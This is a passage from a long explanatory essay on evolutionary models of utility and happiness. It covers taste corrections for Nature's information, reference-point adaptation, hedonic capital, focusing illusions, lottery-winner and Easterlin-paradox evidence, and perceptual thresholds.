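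The individual gives up 9 units of fitness, by its own estimate, to eat 9 instead of 6. This is how the model explains why people sacrifice expected offspring for food and other goods. In the ancestral environment this only looked like a sacrifice, because anyone with both pieces of information would have made the same choice.

#### How the correction works in general

Constructing α starts with choosing any action and finding the local observation that would make it the best choice on all the evidence. For x = 9, that observation is 6. An individual that observed 6 and cared only about fitness would want to eat less than 9. At x = 9, it estimates that it loses fitness at a rate of 6 per additional unit of fat. To cancel this loss, α must rise at a rate of 6 at x = 9, as −3(x − 10)² does. Repeating this step for every action gives the slope of α everywhere, and adding up the slopes gives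 α.

The proof requires that extra units of an action bring diminishing returns and that a higher state makes more of the action worthwhile. Higher values of s and t must both indicate higher states. If the individual chooses several actions at once, doing more of one must not make the others less worthwhile. Rayo and Robson also show that a suitable utility function almost always exists without these conditions if there are finitely many states and observations, and no more observations than states, though it may not have the same simple form.

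An individual's utility function need not refer to offspring, because the split between fitness and correction is not unique. Fitness depends on the action and the state, so one can write utility in terms of those two alone. A creature could then care about food and its health without any concept of descendants. If fitness were kept as a separate term, the individual would seem to need a good idea of how its actions affect its number of offspring, which would be a lot to ask of most animals.

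Rayo and Robson measure an individual's autonomy by how much its best choice changes with its own observation, relative to how much it would change if that observation were the only information available. In the example above, autonomy is 1/4. They illustrate the idea with hikers crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger in total because there are so many to cross. Nature can use fear to keep hikers away from large animals with fangs, since there are few good reasons to approach one. Hikers have many good reasons to cross a river, however, and whether they should do so depends on conditions that only they can see.

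Samuelson and Swinkels explain the fear of snakes slightly differently, in terms of what people can learn from their mistakes. Suppose that each trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. Although the mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, someone who wrongly thinks it harmless will almost certainly survive the first one and stop eating them. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe gets no such warning and has a 63% chance of dying within a thousand trips. People are therefore fitter if they rely on their own judgement about mushrooms but fear snakes even when they believe a swamp is safe.

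The correction can also change how effort feels. In a version of the model in which x is effort, the individual feels the cost of effort more strongly than its true effect on fitness warrants, by an amount that depends on how much Nature knows about the task. The individual also gets some pleasure from the effort itself. Rayo and Robson find it plausible that a ten-kilometre walk with a magnificent view seems to take less effort than walking the same distance to work.

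### What each model assumes Nature cannot do

Both models assume that natural selection cannot pass its accumulated information on to the individual. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages.

The models also limit Nature in different ways. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, Nature cannot teach the organism which signals to trust or give every situation its own utility. In Rayo and Robson's model, Nature cannot make utility depend on local information, but the individual uses that information perfectly and the correction can take any form needed.

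In the earlier example with q = 1/3, the best taste raised the probability of survival only to 0.525, because the organism kept reacting to a worthless signal. If it instead recognised that the signal was worthless and always assumed that q was 1/2, its error about q would be constant. A bonus of 1/6 for accepting would then make it accept exactly when p was above 1/3, and its probability of survival would reach the full 0.556. So a taste can fully make up for a missing fact if the organism reasons correctly from the facts it has, but only partly if its reasoning is also faulty.

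People do not reason perfectly, so Samuelson and Swinkels's assumption seems more realistic. Their single rule for interpreting evidence is an oversimplification, as they admit, but their conclusion requires only that people have fewer ways of interpreting evidence than there are kinds of situation. Rayo and Robson's result is better read as an upper limit on what tastes could achieve.

Even that result depends on the individual not drawing conclusions from its own tastes. Suppose the person with the taste for fat reasons that ancestors must have thrived on about 10 and raises their estimate of the ideal amount from 6 to 9. That estimate already uses both pieces of information, but the taste is still there and pushes the choice up to 9.75, so nature's information is counted twice. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise assume that the organism does not treat its feelings as evidence, and they doubt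 that our ancestors systematically did. They do recommend it for modern people. A pregnant woman who craves some food, or an investor who feels uneasy about a deal, should take the feeling as a sign that such things once mattered, unless circumstances have changed, as they have for anyone who feels the urge to put on twenty pounds before winter. The fat example suggests that someone who follows this advice must also stop giving in to the feeling, or the same information will count twice.

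Rayo and Robson also assume that selection has extracted s, and its precision, from the past. *Ancestral origins of environmental (in)attention* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, organisms inherit a function that indicates how much is at stake in each of many situations. Selection gets the average stakes right, but within any one generation it cannot act on any other property of the function, so errors about particular situations persist even without noise. Such an error would affect behaviour directly. For example, if Nature's information about fat were only as precise as the individual's, the best choice would be 8, but a person born with the multiplier of 3 would still choose 9.

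### The dispute over "gap theory"

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, call Samuelson and Swinkels's account the gap theory of utility, because utility fills the gap between the fitness an organism expects from an act and the fitness the act actually brings. They accept the theory "in general terms" but reject a further claim, which they attribute to both pairs of economists, that the utility of an act is therefore unrelated to its contribution to fitness.

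The logical point is sound. Suppose that organisms are cautious and underestimate both how much good acts help their fitness and how much bad acts harm it. Correcting these errors requires positive utility for good acts and negative utility for bad ones, so utility and fitness are positively related. Other patterns of error would produce other relationships, or none.

It is less clear that the economists ever claimed otherwise. In Samuelson and Swinkels's formula a/b, valuable acts have a large a and so tend to have a high utility. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore find strong urges to eat certain foods or flee dangerous animals unsurprising. Korb and Brumley have a better case against the abstract of a 2014 version of Rayo and Robson's paper, according to which the individual's "degree of ignorance" about an outcome's significance determines the preference for it. Read literally, this leaves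 out the significance itself, but the theorem in the 2012 draft includes it. If everything at stake in the fat example doubles, the correction also doubles, from 3(x − 10)² to 6(x − 10)². Robson puts it more accurately in his abstract for a May 2014 talk, listed in the Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam* (2014), where the preference depends on both significance and ignorance.

Korb and Brumley also argue that utility and fitness should be associated, because feelings are simpler than predictions and probably evolved first. Early organisms that acted on feelings alone had to enjoy what was good for them or die out, and Korb and Brumley think prediction could not later undo this association. They tested the idea by simulating organisms on a grid that chose between two acts, each with a fixed probability of reproduction. When organisms began by underrating one act, its average utility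 reached 0.84 if utility started to evolve before prediction, but only 0.40 if prediction started first.

However, the simulation is a weak test of gap theory. The probabilities never change during a run and the organisms receive no signals, so one act is always right. Once the utility of that act is high enough for the organisms to choose it reliably, any higher value works equally well. Samuelson and Swinkels treat this case as trivial, since rewarding the right act is enough. Organisms whose predictions started out accurate and could not evolve had no gap to fill, yet they still evolved an average utility of 0.74. In a world where the right act varies, a taste that strong would cause mistakes, and selection would weaken it as prediction improved.

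In a separate experiment, Korb and Brumley found that the correlation between utility and fitness was positive when organisms underrated the act, negative when they overrated it and zero when they judged it correctly. The largest correlation was about 0.01. These results also come from comparing individuals who differ in how much they like the same act, whereas the disputed claim is about different acts, such as eating and fleeing. Whether people most enjoy what mattered most to their ancestors depends on where those ancestors misjudged their interests and by how much, and the simulation provides no data on that.

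## Happiness judged against a moving standard

In the models of taste for food and sex, selection sets an organism's tastes before birth and they stay the same for life. Happiness is less stable. A pay rise that delights someone in January may feel ordinary by December, and it may not delight them at all if their colleagues got more. The first effect is hedonic adaptation, the return of felt happiness towards its usual level after a lasting change in circumstances. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) derives both effects from the idea that happiness is an instrument for comparing options, which works better if it adjusts to the conditions, as the pupil of an eye does when it widens in the dark.

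The organism in the model might be a forager looking for fruit. It observes local conditions, chooses where to go and brings home an output y, which depends partly on luck. Output stands for any intermediate good, such as food, wealth or health. The organism feels happiness V(y) once it has the output, so it picks the option with the highest expected happiness. The model treats natural selection as a search for the function V that leads to the highest expected output.

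### Two limits that matter only together

The first limit is that happiness has a minimum and a maximum, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. Robson and Samuelson cite experiments on electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, in which stronger stimulation at first made neurons fire faster but eventually had no further effect. The second limit is that the organism cannot rank two options if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount, ε. It chooses at random among the options that seem as good as the best. In an experiment Herbert Simon reported in 1959, people comparing two weights were right only about half the time when the weights were nearly equal.

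Suppose the best place for fruit yields 10 units on average and other places yield less. Luck makes each yield vary normally around its average, with a standard deviation of 2 units. Suppose also that the organism cannot detect differences in average happiness smaller than ε = 0.1. If happiness rises linearly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 units, each extra unit of average yield adds only 0.05, so the organism cannot tell the best place from any place that averages more than 8 units.

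Either limit alone would be harmless. If happiness had no maximum, Nature could make the line twenty times steeper, and the organism would confuse only places within 0.1 units of the best. If the organism could perceive any difference in happiness, however small, the shallow line would already lead it to the right choice. With both limits, happiness can rise by only 1 in total, so making the function steeper at some outputs means making it flatter at others. Nature should therefore make it steep where that separates the best option from the nearly best.

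Selection could also widen the range of happiness or sharpen perception. Rayo and Becker argue that either change would probably take extra energy or brain tissue, so using the existing range well would still be an advantage.

### Why the best function has a single step

Consider the worst option that the organism still confuses with the best one, and call it the runner-up. Nature's aim is to make the runner-up as good as possible. The difference in expected happiness between the two options is

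∫ V(y) [f(y | best) − f(y | runner-up)] dy,

where each f is the probability density of output under that option. Under the best design this difference equals ε, and no other function V can make it larger. If one could, the organism would be able to reject the runner-up, and the worst option it still confused with the best would be better than under the supposedly best design.

So the best V maximises this integral, which means it should be 1 wherever the term in brackets is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The two bell curves have the same width and cross only once, halfway between their averages. Outputs above the crossing are more likely under the best option, and outputs below it are more likely under the runner-up. Happiness should therefore jump from 0 to 1 at the crossing.

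In the fruit example, the runner-up averages 9.5 and the step is at 9.75. The best place gives the organism a 55% chance of reaching the step and the runner-up 45%, a difference of 0.1. The organism now confuses the best place only with places within half a unit of it, compared with two units under the straight line. If ε falls to 0.01, the step moves up to about 9.975. As ε shrinks towards zero, the step approaches 10, the expected output of the best choice.

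Robson and Samuelson derive the same kind of function in a two-period model. They point out that the jump is less extreme than it looks, because the organism chooses by expected happiness, which rises smoothly with an option's average output.

An organism that always makes the best choice is happy only about half the time. Its choice is the same either way, so the variation in its happiness comes entirely from luck. The happiness function can't reward good choices without also rewarding good luck, since both raise output. Some laboratory evidence suggests that happiness depends on surprise. In a 2014 gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, cited in *Subjective functions* (2025), people's momentary well-being depended strongly on how far recent results had differed from what they expected.

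### The parallel with a bonus

Unlike Rayo and Robson, Rayo and Becker could borrow results from contract theory. Their step function solves a standard principal-agent problem with hidden effort, in which pay has a minimum and a maximum (restrictions economists call limited liability).

Suppose an orchard owner can pay a fruit picker between $0 and $100 a day. The picker averages 10 crates when working hard and 9 when slacking slightly, and luck varies the output as much as in the fruit example. At $5 a crate, slacking costs the picker $5 a day on average. If the owner instead pays $100 for 9.5 crates or more and nothing otherwise, slacking costs nearly $20 a day on average. The owner has strengthened the incentive without raising the maximum pay. In effect, the bonus is a statistical test that the picker passes when the day's output is more likely to have come from hard work than from slacking.

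The picker dislikes effort and the forager has trouble telling good options apart, but the remedy for both is to make a small departure from the best choice reduce happiness as much as possible. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, an earlier version of the article, Rayo and Becker (2004) started with an organism that weighs expected happiness against the effort required. They then showed that an organism indifferent to effort, but prone to small random errors when comparing options, should have the same happiness function.

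### A standard that moves

A fixed step is soon at the wrong level. Suppose a wet year raises the average at the best place from 10 to 16 while the step stays at 9.75. The organism is now almost always happy, and it can't tell the best place from any other that averages more than 12.3. If a drought instead lowers the best average to 4, the organism almost never reaches the step, and all places seem equally bad.

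The step therefore has to move with the organism's prospects. Rayo and Becker call it a reference point, the level of an outcome against which success is judged. When ε is very small, the best reference point is the output the organism should expect from the best choice, given all the information its happiness function can use. This information can include the organism's own past output and the output of its peers.

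#### Habits

Suppose first that luck is fully persistent, meaning that it follows a random walk in which each period's luck equals the last period's plus a new random change. An organism that always makes the best choice should then expect to repeat its last output, so that output is the reference point. A forager who brings home 10, 14, 13 and 13.5 units in successive periods will be happy in the second and fourth periods but unhappy in the third, even though 13 is well above the original 10.

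If luck partly persists, the reference point moves part of the way toward the latest output. Suppose the best choice yields 10 units on average and half of any good or bad luck carries over to the next period. After getting 16 units, the organism should expect 13, since half of the 6 extra units will probably last. More generally, the reference point is a weighted average of past outputs and the long-run average, with weights that depend on how persistent luck is. People should therefore get used to a change to the extent that similar changes lasted in the ancestral environment.

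#### Comparison with peers

Now suppose that luck does not persist, but that part of it, such as the weather, affects everyone equally. If there are many people and they all make the best choice, individual luck averages out and the peer average shows the effect of the weather. The peer average is then the best reference point.

Suppose the weather has a standard deviation of 6 units and individual luck a standard deviation of 2. If happiness depends only on the organism's own output, it cannot tell apart places within about 1.6 units of the best, even with the step in happiness in the best position. If happiness depends on the difference between its own output and the peer average, that range falls to 0.5 units, because the weather cancels out.

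Comparing an organism with others is useful here only because it removes noise, much as a firm might judge a salesperson against colleagues who face the same market. Being ahead of others does not itself increase fitness. In other models, people imitate others' consumption because they learn from it what is worth consuming.

#### Habits and comparison together

When individual luck follows a random walk and there are also common shocks, the reference point is

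own last output + (peers' average now − peers' average last period).

An organism's last output is a good guide to its individual luck, but it also reflects last period's weather. Adding the change in the peer average corrects for the weather. Suppose a forager brought home 12 units last year while the others averaged 10, and this year the others average 7. The reference point is 12 − 3 = 9. The forager will be happy with 9.5 units, even though that is 2.5 fewer than last year, because the others' average fell by 3.

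This formula has an unusual implication for envy. In one example, a person's income stays at 10 while the income of their neighbours, treated as a single household, rises from 10 to 14 and stays there.

| Period | Own income | Neighbours' income | Reference point | Own income minus reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 14 | −4 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

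The rise in the neighbours' income makes the person unhappy in period 2, when it looks like a change in common conditions from which this person failed to benefit. By period 3 the neighbours' higher income is no longer new, and the reference point is back at 10. The person has become used to a lower relative position without earning any more. If the neighbours' income later fell back to 10, the reference point would drop to 6 for one period, and the person would be pleased for that reason alone.

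If only half of individual luck carried over, the reference point would fall from 14 to 12 in period 3 and stay there, so half of the disappointment would last. The same weights determine how fully people get used to their own income and to their neighbours'. This makes the model easier to test, and some evidence goes against it. *Hedonic capital, adaptation and resilience* (Graham and Oswald, 2010) reviews German survey data in which people appeared to adapt fully to changes in income within four years but not to changes in status. Status is not quite the same as relative income, but the model gives no reason to expect this difference in adaptation.

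Rayo and Becker give another reason for subtracting peers' past income. If the reference point were the peers' current income plus half of one's own last income, a permanent rise in everyone's income from 10 to 12 would raise the reference point by 3 and make everyone permanently less happy. Subtracting half of the peers' last income reduces the rise in the reference point to 2, which matches the rise in income.

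### What the assumptions contribute

The all-or-nothing step depends on assuming that happiness carries no penalty within its bounds. Rayo and Becker compare happiness to blood pressure, which has a healthy range but varies with the body's current needs. In an appendix to their 2005 draft, they suppose that some middle level of happiness is best for the body and that moving a distance d from it carries a penalty of dⁿ/n. There is then a trade-off between a clearer signal and a smaller penalty.

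The number n determines how quickly the cost grows. The surprise is the distance between output and the reference point. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best happiness function departs from its middle level by the surprise raised to the power 1/(n − 1). When n is 2, the function is a straight line. When n is 4, it follows the cube root, which gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point and flatter on either side. A surprise of an eighth of a unit then moves happiness half as far as a surprise of one unit. As n grows, the curve approaches the single step.

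The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a similar S-shaped curve in prospect theory, their account of how people value gains and losses. In prospect theory, losses hurt more than equal gains please, whereas Rayo and Becker's curve is symmetrical. Their model therefore explains why happiness should be most sensitive near a reference point, but not why losses should weigh more. The reference point is the same for every n, so the results on habits and comparison don't depend on the step's extreme shape.

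The assumption about what Nature knows matters more. Nature must know how the best expected output depends on past output and on peers, and be able to build this relationship into the happiness function. Suppose instead that the best place averages either 4 or 16 units, and the organism knows which but its reference point cannot adjust. With a single step at 10, the organism in good conditions confuses the best place with any place that averages more than about 12.5, and in bad conditions it cannot rank places. The straight line from 0 to 20 limits the confusion to places within about 2.2 units of the best in either case. Two half-sized steps, one just below 4 and one just below 16, limit it to places within about 1 unit. Rayo and Becker acknowledge that private knowledge of this kind would make Nature spread the slope more evenly, and models with many thresholds develop this idea.

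Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, object that Rayo and Becker rely on "simplifying and limiting assumptions" and describe no mechanism by which happiness could adapt quickly. The criticism is fair, because Rayo and Becker show where the reference point should be, but a brain would still need some way to put it there. They do suggest that people might use their ordinary reasoning to form an expectation and then judge the result against it. The reference point could then adjust even when the persistence of luck changed too quickly for selection to follow, but its accuracy would be limited by how well the person could predict.

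Rayo and Becker also assume that people choose whatever makes them happiest in the current period. Their forager stores fat or helps a friend because it feels good now. Someone who foresaw that success would raise the next reference point might hold back. In the random-walk example, however, holding back would not benefit anyone who gives later happiness less weight than present happiness. Robson and Samuelson study a setting in which such foresight does distort choices.

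### Hedonic capital

Graham and Oswald explain adaptation without a reference point. In their model, people have a stock of psychological resources, called hedonic capital, which includes relationships, health, self-esteem, status and meaningful work. The stock wears away unless people maintain it, and each month it produces new resources that they can either enjoy as happiness or invest back in the stock. They assume that happier people have healthier or otherwise more successful offspring, so selection favours people who divide these resources well over time.

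In their main example, 8% of the stock wears away each month and the flow is proportional to the square root of the stock. If the flow equals the square root, the stock settles at about 39 units and produces a flow of 6.25. Half of this flow maintains the stock, and the other half is happiness. Someone who stopped investing, like a prisoner in solitary confinement, would lose nearly two-thirds of the stock within a year.

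If a divorce destroys a tenth of the stock, the monthly flow falls by about 5%. Happiness falls by more, about 7%, because investment has a higher return when the stock is low and the person therefore invests a slightly larger share of the remaining flow. Happiness recovers as the stock does, and half of the loss is gone after about a year. A temporary strain, such as a friend's short illness, instead uses up part of the flow for a while, and the person responds by investing less. This makes the initial drop in happiness smaller but makes it last longer, because the person has to rebuild the stock afterwards.

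Some events have permanent effects. If a disability also makes someone 10% less effective at turning hedonic capital into resources, happiness in this example eventually settles 19% lower. People with little hedonic capital are also more vulnerable to bad events. If a further loss could push them into a depression severe enough to prevent reproduction, they have to protect the capital they have and can't use it to reduce the effect of a bad event.

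Graham and Oswald chose the rate of wear and the square root to match the one-year recovery, so that recovery is not evidence for their model. Better evidence comes from predictions that reference-point models do not make. One is that income should protect happiness after a loss, because money creates opportunities to rebuild, but should make little difference after a gain, which wears away anyway. A 2005 study by Smith and colleagues found that income did protect people's well-being after they became disabled. Another prediction, that people shift their time towards rebuilding after a loss, was still untested when Graham and Oswald wrote.

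The hedonic capital account does not explain well why a neighbour's pay rise should hurt, except as a loss of status. It also assumes the link between happiness and reproduction, whereas Rayo and Becker explain what happiness is for. Graham and Oswald see the two accounts as complementary, since happiness could both measure success and motivate people to maintain what they have.

The two models differ on what recovery requires. In Rayo and Becker's model, people recover from a lasting loss because their reference point falls, even if nothing else in their lives improves. In Graham and Oswald's model, they recover by replacing what they lost, so a disabled person with few chances to find new work or make new friends should recover slowly.

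## Failing to foresee one's own adaptation

Rayo and Becker's model leaves out organisms that foresee their own adaptation and hold back today to keep tomorrow's standard low.

### When holding back pays

Suppose a forager lives for two seasons. In the first, it chooses how much fruit to pick. Picking x units adds x to its fitness on average in that season and another x in the second, because it starts the second season better fed. Heavy picking also damages the trees, which lowers second-season fitness by x²/4. In the second season, the forager chooses where to look for food, and the best place adds 10 to its fitness. Its expected total fitness is therefore 2x + 10 − x²/4, which peaks at 14 when x is 4.

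At the end, the forager is happy if its total fitness exceeds a standard. Nature sets this standard at twice the first-season fitness plus 6, because a forager that picked 4 units should expect to add 6 more after the damage to the trees. That forager expects a total of 14 and faces a standard of 14, so it is happy half the time. A forager that picks nothing expects a total of 10, which is 4 units less fitness, but its standard is only 6. It will therefore be happy more often, 84% of the time if luck in the second season has a standard deviation of 4 units.

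Each unit picked adds 2 to the forager's total and 2 to its standard, so the benefit cancels out and only the damage to the trees affects its happiness. Holding back increases happiness whenever success today causes later harm that does not show up in today's results. This example adapts one by Robson and Samuelson, who also consider an investment that reduces results now and improves them later. In that case, the early loss lowers the standard, so an organism with foresight ignores the loss and invests too much. If the first choice doesn't affect what the second season can add, the organism is happy half the time whatever it does, and has no reason to choose well.

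### A design that hides the change

In Robson and Samuelson's solution, Nature gives the organism two utility functions. Decision utility guides its choice, and experienced utility is what it feels once the results arrive. The organism is unaware of experienced utility until it takes effect.

As in the foraging models, Nature can attach utility to the results of a choice but not to the choice itself. Investment, for example, once meant clearing fields and may now mean learning C++. With the same limits on utility and perception as in Rayo and Becker's model, the best utility function in each season is again a single step.

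In the first season, the step is best placed at 14, the total the forager should expect if it chooses well. By the second season, part of the forager's luck is already settled. Suppose it picked 4 units' worth but good luck brought in 7. The best place to forage now leads to an expected total of 20. If the step stayed at 14, and the forager could not detect differences in expected utility below 0.1, it could not tell the best place from places up to 2.1 units worse. Moving the step to 20 reduces that margin to 1.0. So Nature moves the step, but the forager makes its first choice as if the step would stay at 14.

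The table compares the forager's expectations with what happens, if first-season luck has a standard deviation of 1.5 units.

| Units picked | Expected total fitness | Chance of happiness it expects | Chance of happiness it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 21% | 84% |
| 2 | 13 | 42% | 77% |
| 4 | 14 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 13 | 42% | 11% |

A forager that trusts its expectations picks 4 units, which is best for its fitness. One that knew the last column would pick none.

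Rewarding only first-season fitness would not solve the problem, because the forager would then strip the trees. This reward works only if the first choice affects the second season solely through first-season fitness.

The design also makes the forager exaggerate how much its total will affect its happiness. Suppose it has picked 4 units. It expects to be happy for certain with a total of 15, but only 61% of foragers that end up with 15 are happy, because some of them got there through a good first season, which had already raised their standard. It also expects to be unhappy for certain with a total of 13, yet 39% of foragers that end up with 13 are happy.

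### What students expected of California

People also exaggerate how much a change will affect their happiness. Schkade and Kahneman, in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), call this a focusing illusion, because people give too much weight to whatever they are attending to. They surveyed 1,993 students at two Midwestern and two Southern Californian universities. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives on an 11-point scale, and others predicted the rating of a similar student elsewhere. After adjustment for demographic differences, self-ratings differed by only 0.01 points between the regions, but Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour, and Californians predicted 0.64.

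Robson and Samuelson use this study as their leading example, although it fits their model only loosely. Midwestern students had not got used to the cold. They rated their winter weather about 4 points lower than Californians rated theirs. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people seldom think about the weather when they judge their own lives, but do think about it when they compare regions. In this account people's attention changes, whereas in Robson and Samuelson's model the standard they judge by changes. The study also compared students in different regions and did not follow anyone who moved.

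A harder question for the model is why people don't learn from experience that they adapt. In a smaller survey, Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated 43% bad moods and 32% good moods, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good. So people can learn about adaptation by watching others, but they seem to learn less about their own. In a 1997 study by Loewenstein and Frederick, which Schkade and Kahneman cite, people expected future changes to affect their well-being much more than other people thought similar past changes had affected theirs.

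In a later model, Robson and Robalino instead assume that people correctly foresee how their utility will adapt, and they use this assumption to explain why workers might prefer rising wages. People might foresee their adaptation when making some kinds of choice and not others, but neither model specifies which.

### Which utility should count

Schkade and Kahneman treat the gap between expected and felt happiness as a mistake that can lead to bad decisions, such as moving to California in the false belief that it will make one happier. They warn that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." Robson and Samuelson accept that the gap exists but deny that people would choose better by relying on experienced utility. In their model, decision utility and experienced utility together produce the choices with the highest fitness, so overriding decision utility can only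 reduce fitness.

The forager that picks nothing is happy 84% of the time and has a fitness of 10, while the one that picks 4 units is happy 50% of the time and has a fitness of 14. Which is better off depends on whether happiness or fitness matters more for an individual's good, and we can't determine that from the model.

Robson and Samuelson acknowledge that nobody has a moral duty to maximise fitness. They add that there is little reason to single out experienced utility instead, since selection shaped it to serve fitness too. This second argument is weak, because pain also evolved to serve fitness and is still bad for the person who feels it.

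But Schkade and Kahneman's evidence does not settle the matter either, because a wrong forecast of happiness makes a choice a mistake only if the person was choosing in order to be happy. Someone who moves to California to care for a parent may be no happier there and still have chosen well.

### How complete adaptation is

#### Lottery winners

In 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness. Samples this small are likely to reveal a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a considerable effect. *Happy Lottery Winners and LT Bias* (Kim and Oswald, 2019) points out that the winners were also less educated. Of the winners, 32% had no educational qualifications, compared with 18% of the others, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

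Larger studies gave mixed results. Kim and Oswald describe British data in which medium-sized wins did not improve mental health in the first year but did improve it two years after the win. Adaptation would instead produce an early gain that fades.

Kim and Oswald think many studies underestimate the benefit of winning the lottery because people who win more have usually spent more on tickets. They asked 5,626 people in Singapore, mostly aged 50 to 70, about their winnings and their spending on tickets. They found a positive, statistically significant relationship between winnings and life satisfaction after adjusting for spending, but no detectable relationship without the adjustment. A tenfold increase in winnings went with a rise of only about 0.007 points on a five-point scale, or 1% of a standard deviation, though Kim and Oswald call the improvement substantial. Most of the prizes were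 small, so we can learn little from these results about the effect of becoming rich.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) provide much better evidence on large prizes. They surveyed almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players, according to *Winning the lottery*, Stockholm University's interview with Lindqvist. Chance determines who wins, so differences between winners and other players can show the effect of the money. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, gives the sample as 3,334 people, including just over 400 who had won at least 1.5 million kronor. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, even over a decade later. They were also slightly happier, but this difference was not statistically significant.

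Lindqvist suggests that happiness reflects how people feel at the moment, while life satisfaction may depend more on whether they have what they think they can demand of life. If so, the result is less damaging to the models, which are about felt happiness. But the winners had not simply got used to their money. Most still had a significant part of it after ten years, and they remained more satisfied with their finances.

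#### Disability and bereavement

The 1978 study also compared people paralysed in accidents with the same control group. The accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the controls did, although their average was above the midpoint of the scale. Many later writers wrongly cited the study as evidence that accident victims recover their happiness quickly and completely, an error that Prati and Senik (2026) correct in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* They also cite a 2008 study by Oswald and Powdthavee, which found that people who become disabled adapt only partly.

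People seem to recover more completely from bereavement. In a 1996 study that Schkade and Kahneman cite, people were again having positive feelings as often as normal within a year of a loved one's death.

#### The Easterlin paradox

At any given time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries report more than poorer ones. Yet in many countries average satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of economic growth. This is the Easterlin paradox, which the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. Some economists dispute it. According to Prati and Senik, recent data show the flat trend in most developed countries and in some fast-growing ones, such as India, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe.

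Robson and Robalino explain the paradox with a standard that follows rising incomes after a lag. Steady growth therefore keeps people somewhat happier than they would be without growth, but it doesn't make them happier each year. In their simulation, average utility also returns to its old level after a single lasting improvement.

Prati and Senik explore another explanation, which they call rescaling. As life improves, people may become more satisfied but also expect more from a life they would rate 10 out of 10. Suppose someone rated their life 7 five years ago and rates it 7 today, but now says it was a 6 back then. If the whole scale has shifted, their satisfaction has really risen by one point. When they apply this kind of correction to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, Prati and Senik find that satisfaction rose substantially, roughly in line with income per person.

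The correction assumes that people remember how satisfied they were, apart from a constant average error. Easterlin instead thought that people recall their past circumstances and judge them by today's standards. People who did that would give the same answers even if their satisfaction had never changed. Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has yet distinguished between the two explanations, and think both may be partly true.

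Even so, their work makes flat averages much weaker evidence for adaptation. Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. It seems more likely that the war changed what people meant by a good or bad life than that they adapted fully to it in about a year.

#### What full adaptation cannot explain

In Robson and Samuelson's model, experienced utility adapts completely to the results of the first period. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting satisfaction of the Swedish winners or the incomplete recovery of people who become disabled. Under this model, permanent income differences within a country should not affect satisfaction either, unless richer people are more satisfied because of their rank. Rayo and Becker's model fits these findings better, because its standard adjusts only partially when luck partly persists.

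Partial adaptation also weakens the case for hiding the change from the organism. If the forager's standard rose by one unit instead of two for each unit picked, a forager that foresaw this would pick 2 units and lose 1 unit of fitness, compared with 4 under full adaptation.

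## Limited perception and the shape of utility

Rayo and Becker's forager could predict what its best option should yield, so a single step in happiness near that level was enough. An organism that comes upon two fruit trees by chance can't make such a prediction. If both trees are rich or both are poor, a single step will often leave it feeling the same about them. In 2001 Robson asked where an organism with only a few levels of utility should put the steps between them. He compared this to choosing the range on a voltmeter. The needle doesn't move if the range is too high and jumps to the top of the dial if it is too low.

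### Steps where outcomes are common

Suppose an organism chooses between two options drawn independently from the same distribution. Each has a value between 0 and 1, and a higher value means higher fitness. The organism has N thresholds, which divide the scale into N + 1 intervals, and it notices only which interval each option falls in. It takes the better option if the intervals differ; otherwise it picks at random and is wrong half the time.

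With one threshold, let k be the share of values that lie below it. Both options fall below the threshold with probability k² and above it with probability (1 − k)², so the chance of a mistake is

½k² + ½(1 − k)².

This is smallest when k is ½. The threshold should therefore be at the median, and the organism will be wrong 25% of the time.

With more thresholds, each interval adds half the square of its own probability to the chance of a mistake. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal. The thresholds should therefore be equally spaced in probability, though not usually in value. Each interval then has probability 1/(N + 1), and the chance of a mistake is

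(N + 1) × ½ × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1)).

Nine perceptual thresholds, one at each decile, reduce the chance of choosing the worse option to 5%. Halving that chance takes nineteen thresholds. If finer perception requires more biological resources, selection should stop adding thresholds at some finite number.

The simplest utility function for this organism is the share of its thresholds that an option exceeds. As N grows, this approaches the option's percentile rank. A tree that is better than 80% of the trees the organism usually meets has a utility of 0.8, however much fruit it bears. Utility rises most steeply where outcomes are most common. Neuroscientists call this principle efficient coding: using a limited ability to tell things apart where it prevents the most errors, or the most serious ones. In 1981, Laughlin derived and tested the same percentile rule for neural responses to stimuli.

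### When the size of a mistake counts

The percentile rule treats all mistakes alike, although taking a tree worth 0.50 over one worth 0.51 does almost no harm. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) assumes instead that natural selection minimises lost fitness. Utility should then be steep both where choices are frequent and where mistakes are severe. Netzer applies this idea to impatience as well as risk.

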